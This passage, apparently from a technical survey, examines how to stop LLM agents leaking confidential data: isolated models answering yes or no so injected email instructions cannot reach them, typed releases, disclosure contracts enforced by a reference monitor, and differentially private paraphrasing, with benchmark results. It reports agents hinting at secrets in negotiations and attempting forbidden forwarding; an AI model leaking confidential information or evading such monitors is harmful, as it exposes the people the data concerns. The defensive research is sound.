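4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the details of the event into set fields, which stay hidden.
5. The main model tells the calendar tool to use those details, without seeing them.

The main model receives one bit about the emails, a yes or no. This restriction is meant to keep malicious instructions in an email from reaching the model, since a single bit is unlikely to contain them. It also limits how much of a secret can leak, but only for the answer in step 2. The details in step 4 may contain free text, so they need the normal check before they go to anyone outside.

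Labels of this kind do not record how many questions have been asked. Joining the label "yes or no" with another "yes or no" gives "yes or no" again, so seven answers that together identify the number of job losses would have the same label as a single answer. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also depend on the agent's past actions. A company could use such a policy to limit the number of questions about each document.

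Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the published tests of Fides, so those tests don't measure how well typed answers work. They found constrained decoding unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks.

*SPA* also makes its isolated model follow a fixed form. It instructs the model to return nothing outside the form and, if the form has an explicit failure value, to return that value when it can't complete the task. This is sensible, because otherwise the model would have to guess. But the failure value is a third possible answer, so it raises the capacity of a yes-or-no form from 1 bit to 1.6 bits.

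### Releases that only trusted code can make

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer, but the model still determines the content. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, trusted code standardises the model's proposed value, checks it against records that an attacker can't change, and issues a release for only one field of one destination. The release lists its type, its source, the destination field and the code that approved it. An explanation in prose never qualifies as a release, and a file path approved for the "path" field can't be used to choose a tool or mark a request as approved.

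The paper's procedure is meant to stop text written by outsiders from authorising actions, but it can also protect secrets. Putting values into a standard form is especially useful. Code that always writes the time as "14:00" removes the two extra bits that the agent could otherwise convey by choosing among "14:00", "2 pm", "2 o'clock" and "two in the afternoon".

Checking an answer against trusted records can catch mistakes that a check of its form would miss. Suppose the agent confuses two dates and enters 3 March, when the Leeds line closes, as the date of the meeting. A check of the form would accept this because it is a valid date, but a check against the planners' calendars would reject it if they had no meeting that day.

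Strict checks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In 400 tests with coding agents, no unauthorised action got through, but the agents completed the task safely in only 231. In 73 of the other tests, the software couldn't parse the model's output. The tests measured whether actions had proper authority and did not measure the handling of confidential data.

### The smallest useful answer for the booking agent

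Suppose the company books rooms by the day, up to 20 working days ahead, in four sizes. The booking agent then needs only a date and a room size, which allows 80 possible answers and a capacity of 6.3 bits. The form has no field for the unrequested extras, such as a refrigerator for medical supplies, that gave readers most of their clues in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

Even this answer can reveal something about the closure. Suppose that such planning meetings always include four managers, plus one HR adviser for every ten job losses or part of ten. With 37 losses, there would be four advisers and eight people in total. A recipient who recognised the meeting and knew the rule could infer from "eight seats" that between 31 and 40 people were leaving. If all 121 possible counts had been equally likely, the answer would release 3.60 bits.

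A request for a medium room, which seats five to ten, is consistent with any number of job losses from 1 to 60 and releases only 1.01 bits. But it rules out zero, so the recipient knows that somebody will lose their job, which may be the most damaging fact. If the agent always asked for a large room, the size would reveal nothing, though the company would waste some space. The date could still be a clue if the planners always met in the week before a closure.

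Someone also has to decide which fields the task needs. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios, separates the fact a task requires from any private detail attached to it, such as the medical reason for an hour's absence. In its tests, agents passed on inappropriate information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated, which is a good reason to choose the fields before the agent reads the source. Every task has a solution that respects privacy, but every tested measure that reduced violations also made the agents less useful.

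### A contract for each disclosure

A typed answer limits what the booking agent receives but not what it does next. It might copy the booking to a calendar that all staff can see, or keep it in memory and mention it to another agent in April. Xu and colleagues address both problems with *Minimum-Necessary Communication*, or MNC. Every disclosure carries a contract with six fields:

> *c* = (*p*, *r*, *F*, ℓ, φ, μ)

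| Field | What it specifies | For the room booking |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Purpose | Booking a room |
| *r* | Recipient | The booking agent |
| *F* | Fields it may contain | Date, room size, number of seats |
| ℓ | Lifetime | Until the booking agent confirms the room |
| φ | Places it may go next, including logs | None |
| μ | Whether the recipient may store it in memory | No |

The contract comes from the application or whoever sets its policy, never from the recipient. A *reference monitor*, a component that every message, tool call and memory access must pass through, enforces it. Before a release, the monitor checks the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and time against the contract. It checks again if an agent tries to forward the released text, save it or read it back from memory.

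Anything that an agent derives from the disclosure inherits the contract and may only tighten it. Marking the new object's terms with a prime:

> *F*′ ⊆ *F*, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ

If the booking agent included the meeting in a weekly report, the report could go only where the original booking could. This works like an inherited label and could bring back label creep for the same reason. But a short, typed answer starts with much less to protect, and its contract expires.

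The monitor also has to recognise a stored copy when it comes back. Eisenach and colleagues propose attaching the limits to a *hash* of the content, a short code calculated from the text. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the system treats the whole file as confidential.

*Agent libOS* limits reuse on the sender's side. Each release has a deadline, and the agent can't pass the permission to another agent. If the connection fails and the system can't tell whether the message went out, it treats the permission as used and does not automatically resend. These rules stop an agent from using one approval twice, but unlike an MNC contract, they do not bind the recipient.

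### Choosing what to disclose

The application's developers give MNC a finite list of possible disclosures, *D*. It may include a full explanation, a redacted summary, a single derived fact and a *receipt*, which reports only a result, such as the time selected. MNC discards candidates that violate the contract or are insufficient for the recipient's task, and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk:

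> choose the *d* in *D* with the lowest *R*(*d*; *H*, *Z*)
>
> subject to valid(*d*) = 1 and need(*d*, *p*, *r*) = 1

*H* is the history of disclosures and *Z* is the public context. The function `valid` checks the contract, and `need` checks that the recipient could do its job with *d* and *Z*. The risk estimate *R* can come from fixed rules or a trained model.

For the Leeds booking, the choice might look like this:

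| Candidate | Meets the contract? | Sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Leeds summary | No | No | Rejected |
| Room size only | Yes | No, it has no date | Rejected |
| Date and number of seats | Yes | Yes | Possible, but riskier |
| Date and room size | Yes | Yes | Chosen |

If the developers had not listed the last candidate, MNC would have chosen the number of seats as the minimum necessary answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum is relative to the list. MNC selects only from that list, so its protection depends on how well the developers understood the task. The method is practical for bookings, payments and other routine requests, but hard to apply when a colleague asks an agent to explain a forty-page report.

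A sufficient answer can still fail. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes whether a form can carry the necessary information from whether the sender selects the right facts and the recipient uses them correctly. MNC's test covers the first requirement and, by checking each candidate, most of the second, but it can't ensure that the booking agent reads the date correctly.

One version of MNC also limits what builds up over several messages. Let *r̂*(*H*, *Z*) be the estimated risk after the disclosures in *H*. The charge for a new disclosure *d* is the increase it causes:

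> Δ*R*(*d*) = max {0, *r̂*(*H* with *d* added, *Z*) − *r̂*(*H*, *Z*)}

Each message's charge must stay below a threshold and, as in OCELOT, the total charge must stay within a budget, *B*. A disclosure that lowers the estimate does not restore any of the budget. The estimated risk can therefore never rise more than *B* above its starting value, though this guarantee, too, depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

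Eisenach and colleagues propose a budget that needs no risk estimate. An agent can't leak more bytes of secret data than it has read, or more than it has sent, so the leak is at most the smaller of the two totals. An agent that reads 64 secret bytes and sends two 50-byte messages has leaked at most 64 bytes. The reasoning is sound, but the bound offers little protection for short secrets. The Leeds memo is about 160 bytes, and an agent that sent all of it would stay within the bound.

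### Tests in difficult negotiations

Xu and colleagues tested MNC on a benchmark that is hard for typed answers because the private information matters to the outcome. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, a set of 200 negotiations where three to seven agents have to agree on a proposal within ten rounds. In one, an agent had to keep quiet about a planned data centre that would raise demand for electricity. The agent explained its hurry by telling another party that a "mega project" was coming, which gave away part of the secret.

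Instructions alone were not very effective in these negotiations. When the agents were not told which items were private, GPT-5 leaked 35.1 per cent of them at least in part, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0 per cent. When the agents had an explicit list of private items and faced penalties for disclosure, the rates fell to 25.0 and 50.7 per cent. Most leaks were hints, and GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5.0 per cent of the items when it had the list.

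Xu and colleagues' experiment on rewriting, described earlier, used these 200 scenarios with each of three models, which gave 600 paired runs for each policy. They call an attacker's gain from the agents' internal traffic the *excess accuracy*. For an attacker *g*, a secret *S*, the public result *Y*, the internal traffic *T* and the public context *Z*, it is:

> ΔAcc = Acc(*g*(*Y*, *T*, *Z*) = *S*) − Acc(*g*(*Y*, *Z*) = *S*)

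If an attacker guessed the secret 50 per cent of the time from the public result alone and 80 per cent of the time from the public result and the traffic together, the excess would be 0.30. The table gives this excess for the most successful of five attackers. The delegated fraction is the share of runs in which the system passed the private work to a trusted program, and the abandoned fraction is the share in which it declined to disclose anything.

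| Policy | Task success | Excess accuracy | Delegated | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 0.373 | 0.326 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Reference monitor alone | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Text-only semantic declassifier | 0.325 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Receipts only, as an ideal case | 0.528 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.019 |
| MNC, core protocol | 0.567 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.040 |
| MNC with a cumulative budget | 0.473 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.077 |
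| MNC with a budget and delegation | 0.378 | 0.017 | 0.486 | 0.006 |

The semantic declassifier rewrites content but does not control its later use. The receipts-only policy did as well as the core protocol, so most of the privacy gain comes from replacing raw information with a short receipt. The core protocol's advantage over the declassifier was only 0.028 (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.051).

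The gain in task success is more surprising. The core protocol's completion rate was 19 percentage points higher than that of raw sharing and 24 points higher than that of the declassifier. Small models may handle short messages in a fixed form better, and the core protocol used 23 per cent fewer tokens than raw sharing. But the declassifier was meant to isolate the effect of rewriting the content, and limits on forwarding and storage should not help agents reach agreement. Xu and colleagues do not explain the gap, so it is too early to conclude that MNC makes agents more capable.

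All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. A stronger agent might negotiate well even with raw information, which would remove MNC's advantage in task success. A stronger attacker might also extract more from the same receipts. The five attackers include two text classifiers, a model that guesses from a few examples, and one that observes when the system delegated, failed or ran out of budget. Xu and colleagues limit their privacy claims to these five. Excess accuracy also leaves out whatever the public result reveals by itself, so a score of zero would not mean that the secret was safe.

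A separate test varied the budget and allowed some delegation. With *B* = 0.1, agents completed 42.1 per cent of tasks, the worst attacker's gain was 0.012 and the system abandoned 24.6 per cent of runs. With *B* = 1.0, they completed 56.7 per cent, the gain was 0.048 and the system abandoned 5.2 per cent. Raising the budget to 2.0 increased leakage, but agents completed no more tasks.

The form of the answer also affects reliability. In 50 scenarios from *AgentLeak*, a model that wrote the permitted message in its own words succeeded 64 per cent of the time. It failed when it made formatting mistakes or copied values wrongly. When ordinary code filled in the approved fields, the success rate was 100 per cent. The detector found no internal leaks in either case.

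### Misuse after delivery

To test the contracts separately, Xu and colleagues gave each policy the same text and changed only the enforcement. Agents tried to forward the text, write it to an outside log, store it permanently or retrieve it after it had expired, all of which the contract forbade. These attempts succeeded 99.9% of the time with the text-only declassifier and 0.4% of the time with the core protocol, which still completed 99.6% of legitimate deliveries.

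The first figure is unsurprising, since a program that only rewrites text cannot stop anyone from forwarding it. The second shows that the monitor worked as intended. A reference monitor without the rest of MNC did nearly as well, letting through 0.8% of forbidden uses. A company that already has a good release checker could therefore add such a monitor to control what happens to approved messages.

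The monitor can control only the channels it is connected to. If the booking agent belongs to another company, or a person reads the booking on a screen, the contract cannot stop them from passing it on. Xu and colleagues assume that the monitor sees every channel they consider. Through channels the monitor cannot see, a company should release only what it would accept the recipient repeating.

### When no short answer is safe

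Some tasks depend on the secret itself. Suppose an outside adviser's agent must work out whether the Leeds redundancies trigger a legal duty to consult the staff. The agent needs the number of job losses, so no receipt would be both safe and sufficient. The company could *delegate* the calculation to a trusted program, called a broker, which would read the memo, apply the adviser's rules and give the result to the HR director. The company could also refuse, or ask the director for permission to share the number.

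Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 tasks to study this problem. Not every task in it had a safe receipt.

| Policy | Task success | Forbidden information exposed | Delegated | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 0.865 | 0.584 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Text-only semantic declassifier | 0.745 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.124 |
| MNC, core protocol | 0.684 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.228 |
| MNC with a cumulative budget | 0.641 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.283 |
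| MNC with a budget and delegation | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.416 | 0.061 |

Without a broker, MNC protected the information partly by giving up on about a quarter of the tasks. Delegation restored most of the lost task success and had the lowest exposure. The full system recognised 95 per cent of the cases in which no receipt was safe.

In the *MAGPIE* negotiations, however, delegation reduced task success from 0.473 to 0.378. The broker usually completed its task, but the agents often couldn't use its result in their plans. Delegation led to 293 such planning failures, compared with 102 under the core protocol. It also used 26 per cent more tokens than raw sharing and took 41 per cent longer. Delegation is therefore worth using when a task can't proceed without the secret, but it is a poor default for requests such as the room booking, where a short answer is enough.

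## Paraphrasing with differential privacy

Typed answers work for a room booking, but some recipients need prose. *Differential privacy*, a relaxed form of noninterference, limits what prose can reveal by making the choice of words partly random.

### The definition for one document

Let *M* be a program that reads a document and writes a text, choosing its words partly at random. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all *neighbouring* documents *x* and *y* and every set *S* of possible texts:

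> Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*]

Here e is about 2.718. When ε is zero, each possible output text has the same probability for both documents, which is noninterference. A common variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow rare exceptions.

Whoever applies the definition has to decide which documents count as neighbours. The strictest choice, *local* differential privacy, makes every document a neighbour of every other. With a small ε, the program must be almost equally likely to write any given text whether its input is the Leeds memo or the canteen menu.

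The limit holds whatever the recipient already knows. Suppose the recipient wonders whether the memo gives 37 job losses or 12:

> odds after reading = odds before reading × (Pr[text if 37] ÷ Pr[text if 12])

What the recipient learns from newsletters, calendars and gossip affects only the odds before reading. Under local differential privacy, the ratio in brackets can't exceed e^ε, so the company doesn't have to guess what the recipient knows. The limit also covers anything the recipient works out from the text. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) explains that later processing can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the source again.

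The table shows the effect on a recipient who thought all 121 possible counts equally likely, and so had a 0.8 per cent chance of guessing the right one.

| ε | Odds rise by at most a factor of | Chance of a right guess afterwards, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 55% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.5% |

Removing identifiers does not give the guarantee that differential privacy does, which is why Xin and colleagues could still match cleaned records to patients. However, differential privacy is a property of the program that writes a text, so nobody can verify it by reading one finished text.

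### DP-Prompt and its bound

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) applied the local definition to paraphrasing. Its method, DP-Prompt, relies on how a language model picks each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and picks one at random, favouring high scores. Raising the *temperature*, *T*, weakens this preference.

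1. The program puts the document in a prompt that asks for a paraphrase.
2. The model scores every possible next token.
3. The program clips the scores, so that any score below *b*₁ becomes *b*₁ and any score above *b*₂ becomes *b*₂.
4. It divides the scores by *T*, converts them to probabilities and picks a token.
5. It adds the token to the text and returns to step 2, until the text has *n* tokens.

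To find ε, compare the probability of the same token *v* under two documents, *x* and *y*, which give it the scores *u*ᵥ and *u*′ᵥ:

> Pr[*v* | *x*] ÷ Pr[*v* | *y*] = e^((*u*ᵥ − *u*′ᵥ)/*T*) × (Σ e^(*u*′ⱼ/*T*) ÷ Σ e^(*u*ⱼ/*T*))

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. Clipping limits each of the two factors to e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*T*), so one token costs at most 2(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*T*. The costs of successive tokens add up:

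> ε = 2*n*(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*T*

This is the bound in the paper's main theorem. The appendix restates the theorem without the 2, although the proof there includes it. The 2 is necessary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a score range of 10 and *T* = 1, the bound allows a token's probabilities under two documents to differ by a factor of up to e^20. If the token gets the top score and every other token gets the bottom score under one document, and the reverse is true under the other, its probabilities differ by a factor of e^19.8.

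With the same range and temperature, a paraphrase of 100 tokens has ε = 2 × 100 × 10 ÷ 1 = 2,000. The factor e^2,000 has 869 digits. In bits, the limit on leakage is 2,885, but 100 tokens of free text from this vocabulary can carry at most 1,661, so the bound is useless.

### What a smaller epsilon does to the text

Reaching ε = 10 with the same range and length would require a temperature of 2 × 100 × 10 ÷ 10 = 200. The last column below gives the highest possible probability of the best next token, which occurs when every other token has the bottom score.

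| Temperature | ε for 100 tokens | Best token compared with worst | Highest probability of the best token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 22,026 times as likely | 18% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 148 times | 0.15% |
| 20 | 100 | 1.6 times | 0.0016% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.05 times | 0.0011% |

At a temperature of 200, the program would pick tokens almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and the memo would have almost no effect on the result. Even at *T* = 1, a range of 10 is too narrow for good prose, because the model would choose the right word less than a fifth of the time.

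In *DP-Fusion*, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict when they ran DP-Prompt on court cases. With a score range of 5, the output was garbled at every temperature they tried. With a range of 50 and *T* = 0.75, the output was readable, but ε was above 100,000, and an attacker choosing among five candidates recovered the hidden details 57 per cent of the time.

Rescaling the scores does not help, because ε depends only on the ratio of the score range to the temperature. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) clips scores to a range of 103 and then shrinks that range to 1, which gives an ε of 1.14 to 1.6 per token. Shrinking the range has the same effect on the text as multiplying the temperature by 103.

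Utpala and colleagues tried to hide who wrote a document, a more modest aim than hiding its contents. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase film reviews at *T* = 1.5. A classifier could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as before, but an attacker's score at identifying the author fell by 46 per cent, or by 26 per cent if the attacker had trained on paraphrases. The researchers couldn't clip GPT-3.5's token scores because its interface did not reveal them. They argue that these scores are always finite in practice, but that would make ε finite without establishing its value. They also acknowledge that paraphrases may reveal postcodes or bank details. One of their sample paraphrases, of a restaurant review, kept the exact prices of a cocktail and a club soda.

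Many programs let a model choose only among its 40 or so highest-scoring tokens, which can remove the privacy guarantee. A token could then be possible under one document and impossible under another, and no finite ε can bound that difference.

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert et al., 2026) compared six private rewriting methods. At an ε of 1,000 per token, DP-Prompt reproduced a short review almost word for word, and at 10 it produced a string of unrelated words. The paper also tested whether attackers could pick the true source of a rewrite from two candidates. If an attacker succeeds with probability *p*, the method's real ε must be at least ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Methods with the same nominal ε had very different results, partly because some count ε per token and others per sentence. Two methods that add noise to a whole sentence's embedding revealed almost nothing to attackers,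 but their output often had little to do with the source. The test can rule out a method, but a low score can't certify one, because a better attacker might succeed more often.

No cleverer algorithm can escape the underlying conflict. Suppose a program must report the number of job losses, from 0 to 120, and be right equally often whatever the true number is. Under the local definition, it can be right at most this often:

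> e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 120)

This gives the same percentages as the first table. At ε = 1, the program reports the correct number at most 2.2 per cent of the time. At ε = 10, it can be correct 99.5 per cent of the time, but the text then discloses the secret number, as any text that reports it reliably does.

### DP-Fusion: limiting the influence of marked words

*Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) criticises methods such as DP-Prompt for treating all parts of a text as equally sensitive. Most of a court judgment or medical report may be harmless, and protecting only the sensitive words lets the program use the rest freely. DP-Fusion protects only those words by changing the definition of neighbours, so that two documents are neighbours if one is the other with a group of marked words removed.

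1. A *tagger*, a program that finds sensitive words, sorts them into groups such as names, codes and dates. All other words count as public.
2. For each new token, the model computes one set of probabilities from the public words alone, with placeholders of equal length where the marked words were. Call this set *p*.
3. The model also computes a set *q*ᵢ for each group *i*, from the public words plus that group.
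4. The program mixes the two as λᵢ*q*ᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)*p*, using the largest λᵢ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance *c* of *p*.
5. It averages the mixtures for all groups, picks a token from the result and repeats the process.

The distance is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, it is:

> *D*(*P*, *Q*) = ln Σ *P*(*v*)² ÷ *Q*(*v*)

The program computes the divergence in both directions and uses the larger value. Since the divergence never falls as λᵢ rises, a simple search finds the right λᵢ.

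Suppose the tagger has marked "37" in the Leeds memo as the only group, and the next word should be the number of job losses. The model gives "37" a probability of 1 per cent without the marked word and 90 per cent with it. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, a limit of *c* = 0.01 allows λ = 0.011, which raises the probability of "37" to only 2.0 per cent. A limit of *c* = 0.1 raises it to 4.2 per cent. Either way, the paraphrase will nearly always give a wrong number or none.

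For one group, the paper's formula for the total over *n* tokens simplifies to:

> ε = 2*cn* + ln(1/δ)

Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so the last term alone is 6.9 and ε can't go below that. In their main tests, which used several groups, ε ranged from 16 to 66. Even at 16, the formal limit would let an attacker's odds rise by a factor of nearly nine million, so the main evidence for DP-Fusion is its results against actual attacks.

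### Privacy and readability in the tests

The main tests used 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the private details. The attacker knew everything in a judgment except one group of details, and chose among five candidates for that group, so random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Perplexity is measured on the original judgment under each method, and lower is better.

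| Method | Perplexity | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary paraphrase after removing the marked words | 1.46 | 27.7 |
| DP-Prompt, range 50, *T* = 0.75 | 4.26 | 56.7 |
| DP-Prompt, range 50, *T* = 1.75 | 8.44 | 28.7 |
| DP-Fusion, *c* = 0.01 | 1.46 | 26.0 |
| DP-Fusion, *c* = 0.10 | 1.43 | 29.3 |

DP-Fusion was far better than DP-Prompt, and its sample paraphrases were fluent. But it was hardly better than removing the marked words and paraphrasing the rest. GPT-4o-mini judged that DP-Fusion's paraphrase conveyed more of the original than this simpler method's in 45 per cent of comparisons at the strict setting and 56 per cent at the loose one.

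Removing the marked words first also gives the stronger formal guarantee. They can't influence a model that never receives them, so their ε is zero. The attacker's remaining success above 20 per cent must come from clues in the public text or from chance, and DP-Fusion doesn't protect the public text either.

DP-Fusion had a clearer advantage on 181 medical case reports in which more than half of the text was private. Paraphrases made after removing the private text scored only 0.50 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary paraphrase of the full report. DP-Fusion with *c* = 10 scored 0.83, and attacks on it succeeded 17.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69.1 per cent for the ordinary paraphrase. But by the formula above, 100 tokens at *c* = 10 give ε = 2,007, about the same as the useless bound for DP-Prompt. A company that adopted this setting would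 be relying on there being no better attacks than those tested.

All of these results depend on how the sensitive words are marked. The guarantee assumes that the tagger finds every sensitive word and puts each in exactly one group, and that no group reveals anything about another. The best automatic tagger that Thareja and colleagues tried missed 3.9 per cent of people's names and did worse on codes. When its markings replaced the human ones, the average attack success rate against a single-group version of DP-Fusion rose from 27.4 to 38.3 per cent. The rate against paraphrases written after removing the marked words rose from 27.7 to 51.2 per cent.

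The Leeds memo is harder to mark than a court judgment. A tagger would probably find "Anna Reyes", "Leeds", "3 March" and the two staff numbers, but it might well leave "will lose their jobs" as public text. DP-Fusion would then allow the paraphrase to reveal the redundancies.

### Later methods with different aims

*DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a tagger to find indirect clues to a patient's identity in clinical notes, such as mentions of their family or criminal record. It then replaces each word in the tagged passages at random and leaves everything else unchanged. The tagger found 97 per cent of time expressions but only 37 per cent of the passages about a patient's particular circumstances.

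The smallest ε they used with their main replacement method was 25 per token, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 72 billion. In their sample text about an invented patient, "unemployed for 6 years" became "dissatisfied for 16 decades", but an eight-year prison term was unchanged. The patient's age and hepatitis C also remained, because the method is meant to keep medical information usable. The result might suit a researcher who is allowed to see diagnoses but not identities, but it would not suit a recipient barred from seeing diagnoses.

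Other methods protect the source from the company that runs the model. In *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a user's computer adds noise to a long document before sending it to an outside model. The noise can corrupt names and numbers, so the computer corrects the model's answer using the original document. This is sensible when the user owns the document, but the corrected answer has no differential privacy against whoever reads it. A privileged agent that forwarded it to the booking agent could disclose the true figures.

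Differential privacy is better suited to questions about many documents. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer from each relevant document separately. It then privately selects words that appear in many drafts and writes the final answer from those words alone. A complaint that recurs in 50 exit interviews can reach the final answer, but a fact found only in the Leeds memo probably won't. According to Zhang, at an ε of about 2 per answer, the system starts to outperform a model given no documents. It can't summarise a single memo, because every fact would come from one document.

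### What counts as a neighbour

The methods give such different results partly because their guarantees compare different things.

| Documents that count as neighbours | Example | What this covers in the Leeds memo |
|---|---|---|
| Any two documents | DP-Prompt | Every fact, including that there will be redundancies |
| The same document with and without a marked group | DP-Fusion | The influence of the marked words |
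| Documents that differ in one rewritten word | DP-IPI | Each rewritten word separately |
| Collections that differ in one document | Private question answering | The memo's effect on an answer drawn from many files |

*Metric* differential privacy replaces the fixed limit e^ε with e^(ε*d*), where *d* is the distance between two documents or words, usually measured between their embeddings. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) adopts it because the standard local definition can require so much noise that the text becomes useless. The protection weakens as inputs become less similar, so it might hide whether the closure is on 3 or 4 March while revealing that the memo concerns a closure.

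A guarantee for one document also weakens when a fact appears in several. If the number of redundancies is in the memo and four other files, changing it everywhere means changing five documents, so the general limit rises from ε to 5ε. Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records, where a guarantee of ε = 10 for each record becomes ε = 200 for the patient. The δ term grows even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 for each record, δ for two records is about 2.2, and a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

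Repeated questions have a similar effect. Methods such as *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) calculate ε for each response, but 100 responses at ε = 10 have a combined limit of ε = 1,000. Zhang found that even the best general accounting method lowers this total by less than 0.0001. *Private-RAG* (2025) instead sets a total budget and stops before exceeding it. It keeps a separate account for each document, so the most frequently used documents become unavailable first.

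Writing one private paraphrase, storing it and answering all later questions from it uses less of the privacy budget than returning to the source each time. The company must then not correct the paraphrase against the source. If a release checker compares five drafts with the memo and sends the most accurate, the choice reveals information about the memo, and the ε calculated for one draft no longer applies. Showing the recipient the source passages alongside the answer would also break the privacy guarantee.

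### Which labels it can lower

For names, the guarantee could justify a lower label if the tagger found every mention and ε were small. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with five equally likely candidates would be right at most 40 per cent of the time. The tested settings of DP-Fusion can't reach an ε that low. A company that trusts its tagger would do better to remove the names before the model writes, and it would still have to check whether other details identify the person.

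The guarantee can justify a lower label for an exact figure only when the recipient doesn't need the correct figure. The booking agent doesn't need it, but leaving it out is simpler than adding noise. The outside adviser in the earlier example does need it, and random errors could lead to the wrong advice. The reader may not notice the errors, since a fluent paraphrase with 52 redundancies looks as reliable as one with 37.

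DP-Fusion covers derived facts only if they come from text the tagger has marked. If the tagger has marked "37 of 120", DP-Fusion also limits how much those numbers can influence a phrase such as "31 per cent", which a search for the original figures would miss. It doesn't limit what a reader can infer from unmarked text, such as the engineer's identity from the mention of long leave. Only the whole-document guarantee covers every derived fact, but the Leeds summary would be a random string of words at an ε small enough to justify a lower label.
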